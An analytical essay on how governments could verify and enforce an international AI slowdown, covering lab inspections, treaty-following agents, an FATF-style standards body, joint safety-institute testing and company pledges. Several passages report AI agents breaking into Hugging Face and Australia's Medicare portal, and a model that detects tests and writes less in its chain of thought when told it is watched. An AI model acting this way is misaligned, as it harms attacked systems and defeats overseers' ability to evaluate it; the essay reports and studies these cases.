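AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection". Instead of waiting for devices that protect secrets, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could see everything, but would not be allowed to make changes. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use.

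This should be quick to set up because companies already collect most of the information. According to the essay, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and all of them keep logs of experiments and training jobs. Inspectors would need permission to read these records, and could use AI agents to search them for suspicious activity. They could enforce much more specific rules than a compute limit, such as a ban on letting AI run its own research, or a rule that allows extra training for medical uses but not for hacking. Inspectors who could see only a data centre's power consumption would struggle to tell these activities apart.

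The obvious objection is that no government would give a rival this much access. The essay argues that a determined government can already obtain most of what inspectors would see, because AI companies keep their secrets badly. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, spies can bribe or coerce staff, and hackers can get in through many routes. If so, the extra loss from admitting inspectors is small. This directly answers Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrecy, but only in part, because stealing a secret takes time and sometimes fails, while an inspector with access to everything could just read it. Companies that work for their armed forces would also have to show inspectors that work, or exempt it and leave an obvious place to hide violations.

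The essay's main precedent, the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, supports its argument less than it seems to. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, but an inspector reading an AI company's code would learn how to build its AI systems.

The inspectors would also see only the companies that governments had declared. To detect others, the essay relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the weaknesses described above. Its claim that verification is "completely feasible" is fair for known companies but doubtful for secret projects. Even so, whole-lab inspection is probably the only proposal that could check detailed limits on frontier research by the end of 2028. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

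### Research that needs eight chips

A ban on AI research would be the hardest rule to check. Scher asks how governments could verify the research restrictions in MIRI's draft. He cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That many chips use about as much power as an electric shower. MIRI's draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without registering them, so people could do much of the research it forbids on unregistered chips.

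Other facts make the task less difficult. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger clusters, which are easier to monitor. Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

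Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Auditors could work full-time inside leading companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power stations since 1978. Software could review companies' code and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Scher particularly favours reviewing every training run at monitored data centres for unpublished methods. A secret group could still invent a better method on eight chips, but it would be caught if it used the method on a large monitored cluster. To avoid that, it would have to build a hidden cluster, which is far more difficult.

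This plan could fail if AI systems become able to do the research themselves. As long as research depends on human experts, investigators can interview them and watch where they work. If AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and far fewer people could reveal it. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem. On the AI Futures Project's timetable, AI systems could reach that point before a treaty took effect.

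A government that monitors scientists' messages and employers in the name of AI safety could also use those powers against its critics. Both Scher and Baker and colleagues call for safeguards but leave most of the details to later work.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Scher and Thiergart's best method for monitoring a model in use is to keep its weights in a well-guarded data centre and watch that data centre closely. This works only for models whose weights are not public, because nobody can inspect every copy once the weights are released.

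Public models also make it easier to get around limits on training, because someone who starts with a capable model needs less compute to improve it. MIRI's draft bans using more than 10²³ operations for such extra training. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would reach that limit in about ten weeks, and the draft does not require their owner to declare them.

A treaty could still prevent the release of more capable models. Scher suggests that governments stop the spread of new models that could do AI research, and allow monitored chips to run only approved models. Public models may be only several months behind the frontier, so the longer governments waited, the more capable the models beyond their control would be.

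### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, legal researchers propose AI agents that would carry out their government's instructions but refuse any that broke a particular treaty. If a treaty banned AI attacks on power grids, for instance, a military agent would refuse an order to attack one. The researchers argue that states could then make self-enforcing promises without letting foreign inspectors watch everything their agents did. The idea could also apply to older treaties, such as those on the laws of war.

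Agents would have to interpret treaties, whose wording is often deliberately vague. The agents could follow the general rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or negotiators could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. Agents would also have to recognise when a government was trying to exploit a loophole or disguise the purpose of an order.

Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make today's systems refuse to violate international agreements. They expect this to be extremely difficult with much more capable systems, for the same reasons that such systems are hard to control at all. A treaty that relied on these refusals would then be least dependable for the systems that most worry its supporters. Current systems do not always respect limits either. In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health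 portal.

The bigger limitation is that a government could show inspectors AI agents that follow the treaty while using others that don't. Its rival would have to check which model was running on every relevant chip, and that nobody had retrained the treaty-following model to ignore the treaty. Inspectors would therefore still be needed, but they would look for different things. Treaty-following AI could be useful between governments that already accepted inspections, because it would prevent officials or soldiers from violating the treaty without orders from the leadership.

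### What nobody has tried

Most of the evidence on verification consists of designs, expert opinion and comparisons with other treaties. Even the 10 MW figure for satellite detection comes from a single analysis, by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His classifier identified every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all of the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that deliberately hid its data centres might make them harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

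They also did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, rather than their own companies, or what either would do after finding a violation. The response matters because most findings would be ambiguous. A data centre that could not account for 5% of its work might be cheating or just keeping poor records, and governments have not agreed how much doubt would justify breaking off a treaty.

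Baker and colleagues want pilot schemes and "red teaming", in which one group tries to cheat and another tries to catch it. Neither would need a treaty. A company could hide a training run in its own data centre and invite outsiders to find it, and American and Chinese researchers could test the same sensors separately and compare the results. Shih and colleagues also call for more testing and for governments and companies to be more involved.

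Export controls offer a more realistic trial than tests with volunteers, because smugglers have a real reason to lie. The United States already has to find out whether buyers abroad still have the chips it allowed them to have, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using this work to develop checks for future AI agreements. Officials could inspect data centres by video, or demand at short notice that a buyer send back particular chips, which a buyer who had secretly resold them could not do.

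## Founding a standard-setting body without a treaty

Verification trials don't require a treaty, and governments have set up some influential international bodies without one. The argument for doing this with AI starts with timing. Comparable treaties took a median of at least 7.6 years to enter into force, while the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in about a year. If a serious accident happens before a treaty is in force, governments will have to respond with whatever already exists. When the Chernobyl accident happened, they already had an agency and draft guidelines, but they had neither when the WannaCry attack happened. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee Jae-min (2026), a law professor in Seoul, expects a global agreement to take years and thinks emergency safeguards may be the only common ground until then.

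Early arrangements could also make a treaty easier to reach, because officials would learn to check one another's AI rules and find out whom they can trust. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a forum where governments and AI companies meet, wants voluntary pledges and shared definitions to come first and binding rules later. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he points to the ozone convention of 1985, which limited no chemicals but gave governments common terms and a place to compare data. Scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole within two months, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

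AI offers a little evidence of the same kind. Many of the EU AI Act's transparency and accountability rules originated in voluntary guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019, according to BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*. In June 2026 Germany decided to set up an AI security institute, following through on a non-binding promise it made in Seoul two years earlier, according to LawAI (2026). But both cases involve governments that already favoured regulation.

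Critics fear that a weak measure will use up the political will for a strong one. A leader who has just launched a standards body can tell voters that the problem is being handled. In the talks on autonomous weapons, for example, twelve years of meetings have produced no binding rule, and Russia opposes discussing the subject in any other forum.

Voluntary rules also tend to fail when companies have the most to gain by breaking them. Miailhe, who wants to start with voluntary rules, says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they move those thresholds as competition intensifies. After the hacking incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Each company judged for itself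 when its safeguards were good enough, though its decision may have been reasonable. LawAI concludes that voluntary reports have not been enough and wants compulsory reporting and the power to investigate in place before the next serious incident.

A declaration alone would not resolve this second objection. The rules of the bodies that supporters want to copy are legally voluntary, but a country that ignores them loses business.

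### A task force that began as a paragraph

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the rules that governments use against money laundering. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989, with three sentences at the end of a list of measures against drugs in the summit declaration (full text at the American Presidency Project). They asked the new group to assess what governments were already doing, consider further steps and report by April 1990.

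The task force first met on 18 September, as Zagaris (1989) reported in *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*. It published its report on 19 April 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. Its 40 recommendations included making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and keep records. The group had 16 members and, from 1991, a small secretariat inside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary, describes the mandate as non-binding and temporary. Ministers made it open-ended only in 2019.

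The FATF reviews its members and does not fine anyone. Experts from several members visit another, compare its laws and practice with the recommendations, and publish a report. France, Sweden and Britain volunteered for the first of these reviews in September 1991. By 1993 nearly all members had made laundering drug money a crime, according to the FATF's own history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

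Reviews among members did nothing about countries outside the group. In 1998 the G7 finance ministers complained about offshore centres that offered excessive bank secrecy, and asked the FATF what to do. In 2000 the FATF examined 29 jurisdictions and named 15 as uncooperative, and the G7 governments told their banks to scrutinize transactions involving them more closely (USINFO's *Press Release on G-7 Finance Ministers Meeting* (2000)). The FATF now keeps a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix their failings under its supervision, and a short black list, which has included Iran and North Korea for many years. Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose its access to dollar payments, so many avoid listed countries.

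The group also reacted quickly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, adopting special recommendations on terrorist financing seven weeks later. It now has 40 members, including China, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating those standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that a similar arrangement could work for AI. Wagman says the group changed behaviour without waiting decades for ratification because it shared out duties among so many governments and companies that evasion became costly.

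The table applies the FATF's timetable to an AI body that governments might announce at the Geneva summit in June 2027.

| Step | When the FATF took it | Time since founding | Same step for the AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | September 1989 | 9 weeks | August 2027 |
| First standards | April 1990 | 9 months | March 2028 |
| First reviews of members by other members | September 1991 | 26 months | August 2029 |
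| Nearly all members have the main law | 1993 | About 4 years | 2031 |
| First list of uncooperative countries | 2000 | 11 years | 2038 |
| Reviews test whether the laws work | 2013 | About 24 years | 2051 |

An AI body could have standards before the end of 2028, sooner than any treaty on the usual timetable. The later steps could also come sooner than the dates suggest, because a new body could copy the lists and the tests from the start. But members would still need time to pass laws, and a group that blacklisted outsiders before its own members complied would lose most of its credibility.

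The FATF also had more legal backing than the three sentences suggest. In December 1988 governments had adopted a UN convention that obliges its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, and the first of the FATF's 40 recommendations was to ratify and implement it. In 2001 the FATF could rely on a 1999 convention against terrorist financing and on a 28 September Security Council resolution that bound every UN member. The FATF turned existing duties into detailed rules and checked whether governments followed them.

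An AI body would have to agree on most of the duties as well. The main exception is biological weapons, which the 1972 convention and Resolution 1540 already cover. Rules against AI that helps people make these weapons would therefore be a sensible place to start.

### What the lists achieve, and who pays

Blacklisting leads banks to move business away, and local companies and politicians then press their governments to comply, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university. Studies of the lists broadly support this. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on the FATF's lists criminalized terrorist financing sooner than other countries did, and that the effect was stronger for countries that depended more on international markets.

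The costs are large too. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country from abroad by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Matthew Collin and two colleagues, who studied payments between banks, found a much milder effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments. Both figures are big enough to worry a finance minister, though neither is exact, because other things can go wrong in a country around the time it is listed.

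Much less is known about whether the rules reduce crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. The FATF found in the early 2000s that many countries had taken a "tick-box approach", passing the right laws without using them. A government can meet the requirements for leaving the list without making much difference to launderers.

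The burden falls heavily on people who have not laundered money. The FATF warns banks against "de-risking", meaning dropping whole regions or types of customer rather than assessing each one, and says that charities have suddenly lost access to banking this way. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending migrants' money to families in Somalia, but a London court made it wait. Since 2024 the FATF has concentrated its listing process on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors. It now puts the poorest countries through this process only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them longer to improve.

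Most countries have no frontier AI developer to regulate. If an AI body cut off every country without a proper regulator, it would mostly punish countries that cannot train a dangerous model, and confirm their suspicion that talk of safety is a way of keeping them out. The body could avoid this by asking little of countries without large data centres, perhaps only that they report when someone builds one.

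### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, set out the most complete plan for a standard-setting body in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He proposes that governments instead found the body by a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, which he thinks they could do within months.

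Members would first agree on safety standards and then write them into their own laws. The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require developers to accept monitoring and outside safety tests. Government institutes and private auditors could supply the staff for this work.

Members might also insist that any AI developing its own successors with little human involvement be closely supervised, and that people be able to stop it. Like the FATF, the body would revise its rules quickly after an incident.

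The body would certify countries and leave the regulation of companies to each government. It would publish which countries met its standards and ask members to trade in AI only with those. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chain ran through a country that did not meet the standards, and refuse to sell such a country advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, Germany its precision optics, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. The body would learn about compliance from the firms that supply computing power and from leading developers that agreed to share information, without sending international inspectors to companies.

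Trager admits that such a scheme would leave gaps. For example, some developers, including Google, own much of the computing power they use, so as suppliers they would be reporting on themselves.

Governments could also give the job to an organisation they already have. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 without a treaty, published 12 non-binding practices for banks' use of AI in June 2026. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence how regulators supervise banks. But the practices are for companies that use AI, and the board's finance officials have little reason to know how to test a frontier model, whereas a new body could hire people with that expertise.

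### Aviation and shipping started with treaties

Trager's other models are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization, which set standards for aircraft and ships. Both were founded by treaty. Governments signed the aviation convention in Chicago in December 1944, and it entered into force in April 1947. They adopted the shipping convention in 1948, but it entered into force only in 1958. These organisations are good evidence that countries will put international standards into their own laws, but only the FATF shows that such a body can be founded quickly.

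The governments that negotiated the aviation convention at Chicago also signed an interim agreement, which let a provisional organisation start work in 1945 while they ratified the convention. Negotiators who wanted a treaty-based AI body could use the same shortcut.

Aviation also shows how one country's market can give force to international standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other governments supervise their airlines as ICAO's standards require. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and took more than two years to recover its rating. This is very close to what Trager proposes for AI, except that in aviation the United States judges compliance.

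### Who could put pressure on Washington and Beijing?

Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The FATF's record offers little support for this. The United States helped to found the FATF, and banks take its lists seriously largely because they need dollars and fear American fines. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for identifying companies' real owners. Congress eventually passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on the grey list. Russia, which the other members suspended in 2023, has not been listed either, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to list it.

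The countries Trager names seem very unlikely to cut off American companies over Congress's failure to pass a safety law. In theory they could stop the American AI industry, because Nvidia's best chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and Dutch lithography machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they are exported.

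In June 2026, Trump told Anthropic to block foreigners from its advanced models, and G7 leaders meeting in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for some countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme would be a certification list, but Washington would run it for its own reasons, including strengthening defences against rivals such as China.

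The members would have little left to withhold from China, which already cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines or Nvidia's best chips. Certification might work better as a reward, giving China access to some of this technology if it meets the standards. But the United States would have to agree, and it restricts chips to stay ahead, regardless of China's safety laws.

Both countries may still have reasons to join without being threatened. American companies would rather pass one set of safety tests than dozens, and Chinese ones could use a certificate to reassure foreign customers. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States to set AI rules and standards (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body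 (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026)). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* describes the companies' offer as self-serving, but also as a mechanism that democratic governments could use.

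A G7 body would be the quickest to found. *International AI Institutions* notes that small clubs can often set policy faster because their members already largely agree. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so Trump would have to put such a body on the agenda. He opposes "globalist regulation", but might accept standards that Americans wrote and others followed.

China might not join a body founded by a few countries. It joined the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) only in 2007, 18 years after the FATF was founded. It also now has its own AI organisation, whose founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the newsletter Card Catalog. Other countries would also object. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts the G7's meeting of national leaders and technology executives with the UN's scientific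 panel, which is based on a resolution of all 193 member states. According to a commentary in Singapore Law Watch, the UN is slow but valuable because every country has a seat.

An AI body founded by declaration could include Taiwan more easily than a UN agency could. Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, but the UN does not admit it. Taiwan does belong to the FATF's regional group for Asia and the Pacific, under the name Chinese Taipei, and the AI body could use a similar arrangement.

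### A law on paper

Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Anyone can look up U.S. laws and executive orders to learn whether companies must report AI incidents, without visiting California. But these documents show only that a rule exists. The FATF relied mainly on that kind of evidence for two decades and found many countries with good laws and poor results. Since 2013, its reviewers have also judged whether a country achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as investigators using financial intelligence. They do this by visiting the country and questioning officials and banks.

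A body that looked only at legal texts might also certify China and fail the United States, because China's written rules on AI safety go further than American federal law. American officials would reasonably object that Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party and that outsiders cannot tell how they apply their rules. But to settle the question, reviewers would have to look inside both countries' regulators, and perhaps their companies, which is the intrusion the plan is meant to avoid.

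As a middle course, the body could review regulators' work rather than companies' models. Reviewers could ask how many tests a national institute had run, whether it had ever delayed a release and how quickly it had learned of the last serious incident. Australia did not learn until September 2026 of a breach that took place in June, and a reviewer could establish this without seeing any code. The answers would show whether a government was trying, but they could not reveal a secret training run. Such a body would therefore complement but not replace the verification methods that a treaty needs.

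### Safety tests as the price of entry

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers make access to their markets depend on safety tests and audits. The plan applies directly to companies, so it does not require states to be certified. According to PYMNTS, the countries would include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, and they would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. Together they have about 2.3 billion people, so no large AI company would want to lose access to all of them.

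Even a single market can change how a company behaves. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored it four weeks later after making inexpensive changes, including privacy notices and an age check. But in 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. Companies will probably accept a few weeks of tests to keep a large market, but would be much less willing to give up a training method that keeps them ahead of rivals.

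The EU has the most experience with this kind of leverage, but its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, attribute the delay to standards and tools that were not ready, and note that the rules for general-purpose models remained in place. A joint standard-setting body could help with that problem, since its members would not each have to develop their own tests.

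American retaliation is a more serious threat. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A group of countries could resist such pressure better than a single country, but Washington would try to make separate deals with its members. India and Japan, which LaForge and Orr count on, were not among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call.

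Market rules also miss some of the greatest dangers because they don't cover models that companies only use internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test. Governments could close this gap by denying market access to any developer that did not let auditors examine its internal models. They could do little about models whose weights are already public, because anyone can download those without a company selling them.

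### Using the law that already exists

Lawyers could start work without any new body. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from heads of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, has already helped develop one way to do this when governments are deadlocked. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which publishes statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections. More than 100 leading specialists signed each statement, and the group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

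The statement on elections shows what an AI version might contain. According to Just Security, it lists what states must not do, such as carrying out cyber operations that harm another country's elections, and what they must do, including "due diligence". The due diligence duty goes back to a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states.

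Applied to AI, due diligence might oblige a government to act when it knows that a company on its territory has agents breaking into foreign systems. But the duty covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, and American officials could not have stopped the agent in Australia's Medicare portal if they had not heard about it. Ignorance would be a weaker excuse for a government that had seen several such incidents and still did not require companies to report them.

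An agreed statement on due diligence could give an AI standard-setting body some of what the 1988 drug convention gave the FATF, which was an existing duty to base detailed rules on. But a statement signed by professors would carry far less weight than a ratified treaty, and governments disagree about the duty itself. Britain and Israel, for example, have questioned whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace.

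## Cooperation already under way among safety institutes and companies

Some practical cooperation has started while governments argue about binding rules. Government safety institutes have tested AI models together since 2024, scientists from many countries write a shared report on the risks, and the leading American companies have promised to accept audits and outside evaluators. Anthropic has delayed training its next model. A treaty would need most of these measures, so their record so far is a fair guide to how well it might work. None of them carries a penalty for failing to comply, and China takes part in only a few.

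### Ten members and three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as the summits' names already did. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing.

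American, British and Singaporean specialists led the members' first joint test, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts about a document it was given, and its command of several languages. Members then compared how they had set up the tests. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to see how well the tools worked together. Singapore's AI safety institute drew lessons from the pilot about testing methods rather than about Llama.

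Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. It tested whether models follow their safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. Both people and another AI model graded the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI model's grades did not always match the people's.

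In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the members tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Again, the members focused more on improving the test methods than on how the models scored. UK AISI names nine participants, all the founding members except the United States. The members have since met in Seoul and published a best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

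This work addresses a real problem, though the results may look small after nearly two years. The wording of a question or the number of attempts a tester allows can change a model's score, so two governments can test the same model honestly and still disagree about it. Under a treaty with an audit trigger, such a disagreement could decide whether a company had to stop. Inspect and Moonshot are also open source, so Chinese testers could use the same tools as the network without joining it.

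None of the network's three exercises has yet covered biological weapons or models evading human control, the two dangers that ministers described in Seoul in 2024. Individual institutes test for these dangers but share less of that work, partly because a good test of weapons knowledge is itself sensitive.

### Small budgets and borrowed access

Official figures broadly support the gap in budgets that Lee and Hedlin describe. UK AISI says its budget is £66 million a year. The American testing centre now has $15 million, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two institutes' combined annual budget is about an eighth of one per cent of that sum.

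Safety institutes are limited less by money than by permission, because most can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's order of June 2026 leaves access voluntary, and British testers have also worked by agreement. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

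Testers with access to a model still can't stop its release. In 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez says that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was in a test. When researchers told it someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. She says the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

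There was no finding of danger for OpenAI to ignore, but the conditional treaty does not settle who bears the burden of proof when results are inconclusive. Negotiators would have to settle this first, because inconclusive results will probably become more common as models get better at recognising tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Yoshua Bengio has led since the Bletchley Park summit appeared in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Independent experts write it, and UK AISI provides the staff. An advisory panel comments on drafts. More than 30 countries, including China, have nominated members to the panel, as have organisations including the UN and the EU.

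The writers have full discretion over the content, so governments can object to a passage but can't remove it. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Where experts disagree, for instance about how likely people are to lose control of AI, the writers set out the competing views and the evidence for each instead of seeking a compromise. The interim edition also included a note from an adviser who thought its language made humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever people did. The report is probably more candid than a text negotiated by governments, but it doesn't commit governments to act on its findings or even agree with them.

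There is little evidence that the report has changed any government's decision. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit and the second about two weeks before the New Delhi declaration, but neither visibly affected what governments signed. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second.

The International AI Safety Report's clearest effect is on other institutions. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has a similar task and the same rule against recommending policy. Short updates between editions began in late 2025, which suits a subject that changes within months. The report's most useful contribution to a treaty would be a common description of the danger, agreed by scientists from both sides before their governments negotiate, though this would not tell negotiators where to set a limit.

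### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework explaining how they would assess severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. As written, this second promise is close to the pause in the conditional treaty, except that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

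By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Lily Stelling and three colleagues then scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria are demanding, and a low score does not show that a company broke its word, because the companies never promised to meet those industries' standards. Still, eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing, and what the others published would not have satisfied a strict regulator.

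The promise to stop is the hardest to check, since a company can rewrite its framework before a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax safeguards if a rival does so, 80,000 Hours notes. There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since a careful company that falls behind loses its influence and leaves careless companies with the most capable models. But if every company has this clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

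Laws nevertheless now build on these frameworks. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act relies on them, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish one. Turning promises into legal duties is useful progress, though companies can adapt to it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its own safety policy. He expects that a company could game such documents fairly easily if it wanted to. A treaty that only required states to make companies publish frameworks would have the same weakness.

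### From a staff letter to a training delay

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the joint statement that *Dossier* attacked. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask it to use them yet. CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the statement as a call for a slowdown, which is more than the signatories requested.

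The statement carried weight because its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time Fist and Khan, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, examined the statement in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They see a downside to slowing down, because advanced AI could bring new medicines and other benefits. But they support creating the option now, through measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated.

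Anthropic's Dario Amodei took this further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought slowing down might buy an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and he warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. His plan had three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to begin while legislators were still working, but conceded that some coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle,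 because competitors who agree to produce less can break it whatever their motives.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. WPXI reports that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, was not responding to a particular incident, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

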